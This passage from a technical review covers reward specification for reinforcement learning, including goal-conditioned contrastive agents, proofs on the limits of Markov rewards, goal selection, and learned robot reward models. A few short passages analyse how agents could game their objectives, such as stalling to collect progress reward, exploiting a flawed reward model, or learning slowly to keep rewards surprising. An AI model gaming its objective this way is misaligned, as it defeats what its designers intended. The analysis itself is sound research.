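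Osman and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that practitioners could potentially skip reward engineering entirely for tasks with discrete actions. Many of their goals already contain the sort of information that a designer would put into a dense reward. In the path-drawing game, the goal is for each agent to be at zero distance from its target, and in a simulated battle, it is for the enemy's total health to be zero. In a task with a key and a locked door, the goal is a hand-made progress score that combines two distances.

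The designers' rewards were also not always dense. In the four grid navigation tasks, PPO received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step or collision, a reward Osman and colleagues describe as close to sparse. In the main comparison, where the goal was a position, the contrastive method did as well as training on this nearly sparse reward in the grid tasks, but worse than training on a dense reward in the simulated robot tasks.

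They also tried seven rewards and seven goals on two of the tasks, and performance varied much more with the choice of reward than with the choice of goal. But some of the rewards were given only for complete success, while even the coarsest goals measured partial progress, such as the fraction of agents that had finished. The experiment is good evidence that a contrastive critic can use a crude measure of progress, but weaker evidence that goals are easier to design than rewards.

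### Longer tasks and verbal goals

Three other papers from 2026 try to help contrastive agents reach more distant goals. Park and colleagues give the agent intermediate goals, or waypoints. They train the encoder to place every state on a sphere with many dimensions, so that a plan is an arc from the current state to the goal. If the state and goal are 120 degrees apart and the plan has three waypoints, the waypoints lie 30 degrees apart. The full method also applies a learned rotation at each step. Otherwise, going from A to B would score the same as going from B to A, even when one is much harder, as picking up a cube is harder than dropping it. When Park and colleagues removed the rotation, the agent failed to learn the tasks they tried.

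The agent also chooses how many waypoints to use. For each possible number n, it rotates the representation of the current state n + 1 times and checks how closely the result matches the goal. It replans every few steps and pursues the farthest waypoint that is within reach according to the critic.

With this method, a simulated agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes by applying forces directly to them, and of up to five with a gripper, without rewards, demonstrations or easier practice tasks. On the eight-cube task, agents using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or random network distillation never reached a successful state in a billion steps. Plans with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the same task, so choosing the number seems to matter more than having waypoints. Making the ordinary contrastive agent look further ahead, by raising γ from 0.99 to as much as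 0.999, did not bring it close to the new agent's performance. The agent received exact positions from the simulator, and Park and colleagues have not tested the method with camera images or on a real robot.

Korniak and colleagues made a simpler change and gave the critic three consecutive actions instead of one, since a sequence of movements shows where an arm is heading better than a single small movement does. The average success rate rose by a relative 93.1% across 11 online tasks and 31.7% across 18 manipulation tasks with stored data, but results varied widely between tasks. With noisy data, success rose from 1% to 42% on one puzzle but fell from 86% to 74% on moving a single cube. On tasks with four cubes, success stayed at 0% with either critic.

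*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the goal's raw coordinates in the policy's input with the direction and distance from ψ(current position) to ψ(goal), where ψ is a learned representation. In a maze, this direction can follow the corridor, whereas the raw coordinates point through the wall. The new policy had a higher average success rate than the ordinary one on seven of nine tasks. The largest gain was on an easy pushing task, where success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%. An ordinary policy with the same number of parameters reached only 4.7%, so the new policy's larger network doesn't explain the gain.

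The new policy did worse on a task where the ant must move a ball, with 12.9% success compared with 22.6%. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to the agent practising on states it had already visited. When it practised on the final goal instead, success was 21.4%. But on two tasks where the agent seldom reached the final goal early in training, practising only on that goal failed in most runs. The best practice targets therefore depend on how often the agent can already succeed.

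A goal can also be a sentence. PRTS is a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and Zhang and colleagues added contrastive learning to its initial training. An instruction such as "open the middle drawer" stays the same throughout a demonstration, so they cannot sample a later state as the goal. Instead, they pair every step with the instruction and weight each pair by γ^(T − t), where T − t is the number of steps left. The weights shrink with distance from the end, as discounted rewards do, so the critic learns from them roughly how close the robot is to finishing.

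Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on four simulated benchmarks and 14 real-world tasks, with particularly large gains on long tasks and unfamiliar instructions. Their method needs no reward labels, but it weights steps as if every demonstration ended in success. If the robot's operator had opened the wrong drawer, the last steps would still have received the highest weights.

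## What a target state leaves out, and who chooses the goals

Goal-reaching methods treat a task as a state to reach. This works for "open the middle drawer", but many ordinary instructions are about how the agent reaches a state or what it does afterwards.

### Four harder instructions

For the instruction "Open the drawer without touching the cup," the obvious target state has the drawer open and the cup where it started. But a robot that knocks the cup over and puts it back reaches the same state as one that never touched it. Accepting a larger set of final states doesn't help, because the difference lies in what happened earlier. A reward on each step can express the instruction if the sensors register contact. The robot earns a reward of 1 for opening the drawer, and the episode ends with no reward if the gripper touches the cup.

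A single target state is too narrow for an instruction like "keep the room tidy", because many arrangements are tidy. A robot that tried to match a photograph of the tidy room might take a book away from someone who was reading it. The robot should instead get a reward for every step the room spends in a set of tidy states, though someone still has to define that set.

Suppose a robot must visit A and then B, but its state records only its position. Arriving at B then looks the same whether or not the robot went to A first. If the robot starts midway between them, with A on the left, it must go left from the midpoint to reach A and later go right from the same spot to reach B. No fixed choice of direction at the midpoint can do both. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has been to A solves the problem. A *reward machine* generalizes this idea, and *Learning Optimal and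 Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a small automaton that assigns rewards according to the agent's history.

When the instruction is "Do it as she would like," the reward has to come from her judgment, or from a model that predicts it. She may care about noise or interruptions, and she may not be able to list everything she cares about in advance, but she can watch a recording of the whole episode and judge it.

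| Instruction | One target state | Set of target states | Reward on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer without touching the cup | No | No | Yes, if the sensors register contact |
| Keep the room tidy | No | Yes, if the robot must stay in the set | Yes |
| Visit A, then B | No | No | Only if the state records the visit to A |
| Do it as she would like | No | No | Only if it reflects her judgment of the history |

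An instruction can also concern things that never happen. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever returning. If the designer knows the building a robot works in, the reward could penalise every state from which the robot cannot get back to the start. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward can express such an instruction in every environment, so the designer would have to change the list of penalised states when the robot moved to another building.

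### A small task that provably fails

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

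Their main example has two states and two actions. The states could be a left room and a right room, and the actions could be pressing button 1 or button 2, which are both in each room. A robot starts in the left room, and pressing either button sends it to the other room. The task is to use a different button in each room.

Let L₁ be the total discounted reward from always pressing button 1 in the left room, and define L₂, R₁ and R₂ in the same way. The return of a policy is one L plus one R. If V₁₂ is the return for pressing 1 on the left and 2 on the right, then

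V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (L₁ + R₂) + (L₂ + R₁) = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

For both acceptable policies to beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can rank the policies this way. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or where the buttons send the robot, doesn't help.

A reward for only one of the acceptable policies is easy to write. The robot could earn 1 for pressing button 1 on the left and 1 for pressing button 2 on the right. The other acceptable policy would then have a return of 0, the worst possible. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. The impossibility therefore matters only if defining a task takes more than specifying a single desired behaviour. They argue that it usually does, because training seldom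 finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real instructions fail. But a person might ask an agent to pick any direction on a grid and always move that way, which is another of the paper's examples of a task with no suitable reward.

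For a known environment, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. Knowing the environment matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### When a preference can become a reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is true. It starts with someone's preferences between histories, including gambles over which history will occur.

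The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

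If preferences meet these conditions, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for a new step t can then be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). If the woman in the fourth instruction rates the episode so far at 0.3, and the next step raises her rating to 0.7, that step earns 0.4. Such judgments of whole histories can therefore be turned into a reward for each step, but computing that reward may require remembering the whole history.

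A fifth condition is needed for a Markov reward. The utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h must have the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Putting the same first step before two histories can then shrink the preference between them, but never reverse it. The button task breaks this rule. After button 1 on the left, button 2 is better on the right, and after button 2 on the left, button 1 is better. If the state records the last button pressed, the problem disappears, and the robot can simply earn 1 whenever it switches buttons.

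Memory doesn't repair violations of the first four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals with incomparable values, which break completeness. Strict priorities break continuity. Suppose the robot earns 1 for opening the drawer and loses 1,000 for touching the cup. If it always opens the drawer, with a 0.05% chance of touching the cup, its expected reward is 0.5, which is better than the 0 it gets for standing still. If avoiding contact came strictly first, standing still would be better. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the robot will accept, but not to zero. This seems a minor loss, since few people would want a robot that stays still whenever moving carries any risk.

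Limits are a more serious problem because engineers use them all the time. Suppose the robot may touch the cup in at most 1% of episodes. Policy A opens the drawer half the time and never touches the cup. Policy B always opens the drawer but touches the cup 2% of the time, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. If the robot instead stands still in half the episodes under each policy, A opens the drawer 25% of the time and B 50%. B's contact rate falls to 1%, which is within the limit, so B is now better even though both policies changed in the same way. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can violate independence.

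Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking that combines several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. They also show that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion across all possible trajectories. For example, someone may reasonably prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, but an ordinary agent takes the gamble because its average return is higher, at 5.5. A designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes get around this limitation.

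One alternative is to keep the rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can specify any set of deterministic policies. In the button task, one reward could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals were above zero.

Another is linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach B" and "never touch the cup". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* ranks reward machines below it because they can't express requirements on infinite sequences. But Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared how 17 methods rank policies and found that linear temporal logic and reward machines can each express tasks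 the other can't. For example, a reward machine with discounting can rank a fast success above a slow one and both above failure, which a logical formula can't do when nothing is random, because it is only true or false of a run. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of these methods are too difficult to optimise in general.

### Goals as images or sentences

A goal image is easy to supply, but it usually contains too much. A picture of an open drawer also shows where the cup is and how the light falls. Lintunen and colleagues describe a 2018 system called RIG, which turns images into short lists of numbers φ and uses the reward

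r = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖,

with a weight for each number. Suppose the first number is how far open the drawer is and the second is the position of the cup, and the goal is (1, 0). A fully open drawer with a displaced cup, (1, 0.5), is 0.5 from the goal. A drawer that is only 60% open with the cup in place, (0.6, 0), is 0.4 away and scores better. If squared differences in the cup's position count only a quarter as much, the first distance falls to 0.25 and the order reverses. The image is the same in both cases, so the weights decide what the task is.

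A goal written as a sentence usually specifies too little. "Open the drawer" doesn't mention the cup, and there is no natural way to measure the distance between the words and a camera image. A scorer therefore has to decide whether what happened satisfies the sentence, as the language-conditioned reward models in the next section do.

People can also convey a goal by demonstrating it. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) assume that a single state can summarise many useful tasks. Their agent infers that state from one demonstration, allowing for how easy each goal is to reach, and then goes there. Suppose a demonstration fits two goals equally well, but the average path fits the first goal twice as well as the second. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the second is now twice as likely as the first, because the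 demonstration is less likely to fit the second by accident.

Their method outperformed earlier ones at imitating a single demonstration, including on control tasks that had no goal state. This supports using one state to summarise many movement tasks. Wantlin and colleagues suggest that cooking a recipe might require sub-goals or a description in words. They also cite a proof that any reward-maximising task can be turned into a goal-reaching task if the state is large enough, but designing that state may be difficult.

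### Choosing what to practise

An agent that trains without supervision also needs a way to choose its goals. Wantlin and colleagues' agent chooses states it has rarely visited, which works much like a novelty bonus. Other methods choose goals based on how well the agent is doing. The table shows five drawers that a robot could practise opening.

| Drawer | Earlier success rate | Current success rate, p | p(1 − p) | Change |
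|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | +30 points |
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Opens at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Losing the skill | 90% | 60% | 0.24 | −30 points |

One approach is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty, where the outcome is most uncertain. If p is the robot's probability of success, p(1 − p) measures this uncertainty, and it is zero for drawers the robot always or never opens. Lintunen and colleagues cite Florensa and colleagues (2018), who significantly reduced the number of training examples an agent needed by choosing suitable goals. According to Wantlin and colleagues, that method works in simple settings but can perform poorly when goals have many dimensions. Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty also has a version of the noisy television problem, because a drawer that opens at random looks as worthwhile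 as one the robot is learning to open.

Competence progress avoids this by using the change in the success rate. CURIOUS, a 2019 system that Lintunen and colleagues describe, favours goals on which the agent is getting better or worse, so it also returns to skills it is losing. The change is hard to measure, however. If the robot compares two batches of ten attempts at the random drawer, the success rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance. Larger batches reduce this error but make the robot slower to detect real progress.

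Some evidence suggests that people choose goals in a similar way. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving. These experiments support competence progress as a description of human behaviour, but they don't necessarily show that it is the best way to train a robot.

None of these measures separates useful goals from pointless ones. Moving a spoon three centimetres to the left may be as hard as putting it away. A language model could propose goals that people care about, such as putting the spoons in the drawer. Those goals would not necessarily be within the robot's abilities, so the robot would still need an estimate of difficulty or progress. Each goal would also need a scorer to detect when the robot had achieved it.

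### Subjective functions

Gershman asks how an agent could create its own objectives. A lower level of the agent pursues a goal g, and an upper level chooses g using what he calls a subjective function, which depends on the agent's own internal state. His main candidate is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors

δ = R_g(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where R_g is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of the value. If V̂ stays fixed during the calculation, the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving

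U = V − V̂,

where V is the true value. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that will turn out better than it expects, and it loses interest in a goal once its estimate is accurate.

If the current success rates in the table are the true values and the earlier rates are the agent's estimates, the drawer it is learning to open scores +0.3 and the mastered, locked and random drawers score 0. The drawer it is getting worse at opening scores −0.3. Gershman sees avoiding disappointments as an advantage, but here the agent avoids practising a skill that needs practice, and does so until its estimate has fallen. CURIOUS would go back to that drawer.

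The same property gives the agent a reason to avoid information that would correct an optimistic estimate. Gershman connects this with people at risk of Huntington's disease who avoid genetic testing. This similarity to human behaviour supports the theory as psychology, but avoiding such information is a fault in a robot that needs accurate estimates of its abilities.

It is also unclear how the agent would compute U before trying a goal. To expect a pleasant surprise, it has to predict that its estimate is too low, for example from a record of past errors. Gershman presents theory and existing psychological findings but no new experiments, and acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. It is unknown how well the framework would work with a very large set of possible goals.

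The main objection to having an agent choose its own goals is that it needs a further objective to choose them by, and the designer supplies that objective. For example, an agent might choose which drawer to practise on using the designer's criterion for which drawers are worth practising on. In Gershman's framework this objective is explicit, since the subjective function is the value function of the upper level, which sets the goal. He also notes that any such two-level problem can be rewritten as one ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state. The practical benefit of using two levels is that the lower level has a smaller problem to solve once the goal is fixed.

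If the agent chose that too, it could declare every state maximally rewarding. Gershman notes that this is why methods that learn their own training objectives usually tie them to an outside measure of task performance. He argues that expected prediction error is hard to cheat, because if everything were rewarding, nothing would be a surprise. But an agent could still cheat by learning slowly, which would keep its estimates low and its rewards surprising. Gershman replies that this would reduce the value the agent could obtain, but he doesn't show that the loss would always outweigh the extra surprise.

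The designer also decides which goals are available. Gershman's main version lets the agent choose a single state as its goal, although he says the approach extends to other families of rewards. If the agent can choose only single states, and states don't record where it has been, it could choose the goal of reaching B but not the goal of visiting A before B.

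## How reward models are learned and what their scores mean

A robot told to "do it as she would like" needs a reward model learned from evidence of what she likes. The evidence may be demonstrations, pictures of finished tasks, or her choices between recordings. Researchers also use the order of frames in a video and the training histories of earlier agents. None of these sources fully determines the reward.

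### Preferences

Suppose she watches two recordings of the arm opening the drawer and picks the better one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each episode a utility u and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If a quiet episode A has a utility of 2.0 and a noisy episode B has 0.9, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 0.75. Training adjusts the network that computes the utilities to make people's actual choices more probable. The loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29, if the person picks A, and −log 0.25, or 1.39, if the person picks B. The same method trains many of the reward models for chatbots.

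Only the difference between the utilities matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. For the same reason, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. The constant matters if the agent can end an episode early, because a positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong it.

The size of the gaps between scores is uncertain too. If someone picks A over B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so a large gap may mean only that the choice was easy. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) says that preferences determine a reward only up to monotone transformations (changes that keep the order). Order alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, though the paper calls it sufficient for training effective policies. Suppose three episodes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of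 the worst or the best is worth 1.5, which beats getting the middle episode for certain. With utilities of 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same but the certain option is better. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, enough choices would determine the gaps, but nothing guarantees that people choose this way.

### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Yu and colleagues point out that the problem is ill-posed because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose the expert always opens the middle drawer, which has a brass handle. A reward for opening the middle drawer would explain this, and so would a reward for pulling brass handles. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy optimal. Potential-based shaping can turn any reward that fits into infinitely many others, because it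 leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by assuming that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z,

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three behaviours are possible, and the demonstrators open the drawer 80% of the time, touch the handle and stop 10% of the time, and do nothing 10% of the time. Opening the drawer must then earn log 8, or 2.08, more than either alternative. A reward of 0 everywhere would predict each behaviour a third of the time, so this method rejects it. It still can't choose between the middle drawer and the brass handle. More demonstrations on the same chest wouldn't help, but a few with the handles swapped would.

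Newer versions train a policy and a reward model against each other. The reward model learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce trajectories that are harder to distinguish from the expert's. According to Yu and colleagues, a common version called AIRL learns the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best action in the same state. This function depends on how the world responds to actions, so the score may become wrong if the drawer starts to stick.

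### Success examples and the order of frames

Providing pictures of a finished task is less work than demonstrating how to do it. A designer can collect pictures of a chest with its top drawer open, train a classifier to distinguish them from pictures where it is closed, and reward the agent with the classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is done. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, notes that this kind of model can reject only the failed outcomes that its negative examples cover. If every negative example shows a chest with all its drawers closed, the classifier may accept a picture in which only the bottom drawer is open.

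Videos of successful demonstrations can be given progress labels with very little work. In a video with T frames, frame t gets a progress score of t/T. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this assumes later states are closer to completion, which is only roughly true even in successful demonstrations. For example, the state of reaching a handle is labeled 0.8 if one person gets there at frame 40 of 50, but 0.9 if a slower person gets there at frame 90 of 100. Any fumbling along the way also counts as progress.

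The assumption doesn't hold at all for failed attempts. Some methods therefore play part of a successful video backwards and label the reversed frames with decreasing scores. This trains the model to lower its scores, but the survey points out that real setbacks happen forwards in time. For example, a cup falling off a table doesn't look like a reversed video of someone picking it up.

### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

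Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learned a reward for training new agents. In each training run, which they call a lifetime, an agent starts with a random policy and trains for many episodes on the learned reward alone. The method calculates how a small change to that reward would have changed the agent's policy, and therefore the task reward the agent collected. It then adjusts the learned reward to increase the total task reward over the lifetime, and repeats this with new agents and new tasks.

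In one test, each agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes in which to find an invisible goal and keep returning to it. The goal moved only between lifetimes. At first, the learned reward favoured places the agent hadn't visited, much like a count bonus. Once the agent had found the goal, the reward favoured going back there. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with a count bonus, which kept encouraging them to explore after they had found the goal.

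In another test with three objects, object A was worth between −1 and 1, C between 0 and 0.5, and B never more than 0. Under the learned reward, agents tried A and C in separate episodes and then returned to the better one. Trying A can lower that episode's return, and a reward learned to maximise single-episode return did worse. When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which made the agent less committed to its current choice and quicker to adapt.

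The learned reward also worked for agents with reversed controls, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues explain that this is because it scores changes in the state, not the actions that cause them. Policies transferred from earlier lifetimes did badly when the controls were reversed, but when the controls stayed the same, one policy-transfer method beat the learned reward because its agents didn't have to start from scratch. All the experiments used small grid worlds. They also needed a task reward in every lifetime used for learning, so the method makes existing task rewards more useful, but someone still has to write them.

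### Five questions a score can answer

A general reward model takes an instruction as an input, so engineers don't have to train a new model for each task. Most recent ones start from a vision-language model, which already connects words such as "middle drawer" with what a camera shows. The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts them by what their output represents, and the differences are easiest to see after an agent has a setback.

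Suppose the middle drawer is 80% open and the arm needs two more steps to finish. The handle then slips, and the drawer slides back to 10% open. The arm is still beside the handle, and its policy will finish in ten steps. The task gives a reward of 1 when the drawer is fully open, and γ is 0.99.

| Question | Correct answer before the slip | Correct answer after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Is it done? | No | No |
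| How far along is it? | 80% | 10% |
| Which state is better? | This one | The one before the slip |
| What return remains? | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Combination | Not done, 80% open | Not done, 10% open, handle slipped |

A success detector's output does not change after the slip. The expected return hardly changes because the policy will recover, although it would fall to 0 for a policy that always gave up after a slip. Some models in the same family instead estimate the time left, which here would rise from two steps to ten. A progress model that has only learned to track elapsed time would raise its score after the slip. The survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, tests for this fault.

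Models that compare states may return a signed number instead of a choice. Robo-Dopamine, for example, divides each forward step by the distance remaining and each backward step by the progress made so far. The drawer's slip from 80% to 10% scores −0.7/0.8, or −0.88, and pulling it back to 80% scores 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. This uneven scaling keeps the running total of progress between 0 and 1.

An engineer who doesn't know what a model's score measures can easily misuse it. Any score that ranks two recordings correctly is enough to choose the better one. But if the arm received its progress score as a reward at every step, it could get more reward by holding the drawer at 80% than by finishing, just as it could by resting on the handle. Rewarding the change in progress avoids this.

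### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained general reward models to grade finished episodes from 1 to 5. To choose this scale, they first trained models on simulated tasks to predict three kinds of score: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five levels. They then trained policies on the predicted scores. Policies trained on success-or-failure scores did significantly worse than those trained on either kind of progress score. The two kinds of progress score worked about equally well, and the team chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently.

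They also asked whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. Across three simulated tasks, accuracy on held-out episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the trained policy's performance. The test compared one untrained base model with versions of it at different stages of training. The result is good evidence that training a reward model further improves the resulting policy, but weaker evidence that a benchmark can rank unrelated reward models, because two models with the same average error can make very different mistakes. A policy might learn to exploit a model that always gives full marks for opening the wrong drawer, while scattered errors might largely average out.

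The main obstacle was a shortage of failed attempts in the data. Most large robot datasets were made to teach robots by imitation, so people recorded tasks being done correctly. One of the largest, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and Lee and colleagues gave a grade of 5 to every demonstration they used from it. A model trained only on these could grade them all correctly by always answering 5.

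They created failures from the successful videos in two ways. The first was to keep the video and change the instruction. This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes. One language model describes the video and plans a set of instructions that it would satisfy to different degrees, a second writes them, and the first checks the result. For a video that ends with the gripper still holding the open middle drawer, the instructions could look like this:

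| Grade | Meaning | Possible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Meets every requirement | Open the middle drawer |
| 4 | Misses one minor requirement | Open the middle drawer and let go of the handle |
| 3 | Good progress, but misses major requirements | Open the middle drawer and take out the spoon |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal | Move everything in the middle drawer to the table |
| 1 | No relevant change | Open the top drawer |

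The second way was to keep the instruction but cut the video short. If the recording stops when the gripper reaches the handle, the same demonstration becomes an example of minimal progress. Lee and colleagues added 9,337 real robot episodes from a project called RoboArena, which include natural failures that people had graded. The full dataset had 54,135 examples, and no task description appeared in both the training and test sets. People checked every example in the test set.

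Changing the instruction teaches a model to compare the video with the words, and cutting a video short teaches it that an unfinished task earns partial credit. Neither method creates a video of something going wrong, so mistakes such as a robot dropping a cup appear only in the natural failures.

Leaving out the artificial failures raised the smaller RoboReward model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, but barely changed its error on the RoboArena episodes, which went from 0.806 to 0.797. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single robot setup, doesn't cover enough kinds of failure by itself. That is plausible, but the same methods produced the artificial failures used in training and the failures in the rest of the test set, so training on similar examples may also have helped. The experiment doesn't show that artificial failures help a model to recognise natural ones.

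Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on the 2,831 test examples. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the lowest error at 0.665, or about two thirds of a grade. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, followed by GPT-5 with 0.811 and the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model with 0.845. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped create and check the labels. Newer models have since appeared, so the ranking is little help in judging which general-purpose models are best now.

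The error also varies widely between robots. On videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel, the larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 grades, twice its average error.

The final test used the larger model to train a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and then practised for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks, with a reward at the end of each episode. The rewards came from a person, from RoboReward or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives the success rates in 20 trials.

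| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved the arm's performance without anyone grading its attempts. It is less certain how close it came to human grading, since the gap was two trials out of 20 on the drawer task and five on the monkey task. The model with the lower benchmark error also produced the better policy on both tasks, which agrees with the simulation result but compares only two models.

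### Robometer

A successful video that has been cut short is easy to label, but someone has to watch a real failure to grade how far it got. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues avoided the need for these grades by asking only which of two videos is better. Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many ungraded failures.

Robometer adds up three losses. The first trains it to predict progress in successful demonstrations, using the position of each frame as the label. The second trains it to detect success, and normally the last frame is labeled as the success. Because some operators kept recording after they had finished, the researchers watched ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. The third trains it to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction. Robometer receives both videos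 together and directly outputs the probability that one is better than the other, so unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it doesn't give each video a separate utility.

The pairs of videos come from three sources:

- A successful attempt and a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- Two videos of different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction is better and the other gets a progress score of 0.
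- A successful video and a version with part of it played backwards.

Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

Liang and colleagues measured the benefit of the comparisons on videos from places not in the training data. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, to check whether the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly. The correlation was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 with comparisons and failed attempts. The correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so a model can do very well on this measure and still be poor at recognising failures.

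On the same ranking test, the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 and the larger one scored 0.47, even though the smaller model's grades are less accurate on RoboReward's own benchmark. Which model is better depends partly on what the benchmark measures. Robometer scored 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, so its lead over RoboReward came from both its training method and its larger dataset.

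They also used both models to train a real robot arm. On a simple task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which was trained to grade finished episodes but here also had to decide when an episode was finished.

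### Rewards from world models

A world model predicts what a camera will show next. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses two world models to produce a reward. The first receives a picture of the starting scene and an instruction, and generates a video of the task until it predicts that the task is done. The last frame becomes the goal image. The second predicts what the camera would show after each of the policy's actions, so the policy can practise without a real robot. The reward is higher when the predicted picture looks more like the goal image, and the policy gets a bonus when the second model predicts that the task is done.

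This saves someone from photographing the goal, but the generated picture, like any goal image, still specifies more than the task requires. If the first model generates a picture of the wrong drawer open, the policy will learn to open that drawer. A mistake in the second model can affect both the practice and the reward, for example if it predicts that a drawer opens when the gripper has missed the handle.

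Tang and colleagues call the reward unsupervised, although they train the task-completion predictor on labelled examples. They report an average improvement of 37.5% over other training methods in unfamiliar settings. Their data came from a simulator with four simple tasks, such as pushing an object and putting one in a container. A motion planner produced more than 300,000 examples for training the world models. Collecting that many with a real arm would be much harder.

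## Whether learned reward models hold up on new tasks and robots

A reward model may correctly score its training videos, such as those of a robot arm opening the middle drawer of a chest, but still fail on a new instruction, object or robot. Researchers call success in any of these cases generalisation, but each kind needs a different test.

| What is new | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Wording | Score the same video under "open the middle drawer" and "pull out the second drawer" |
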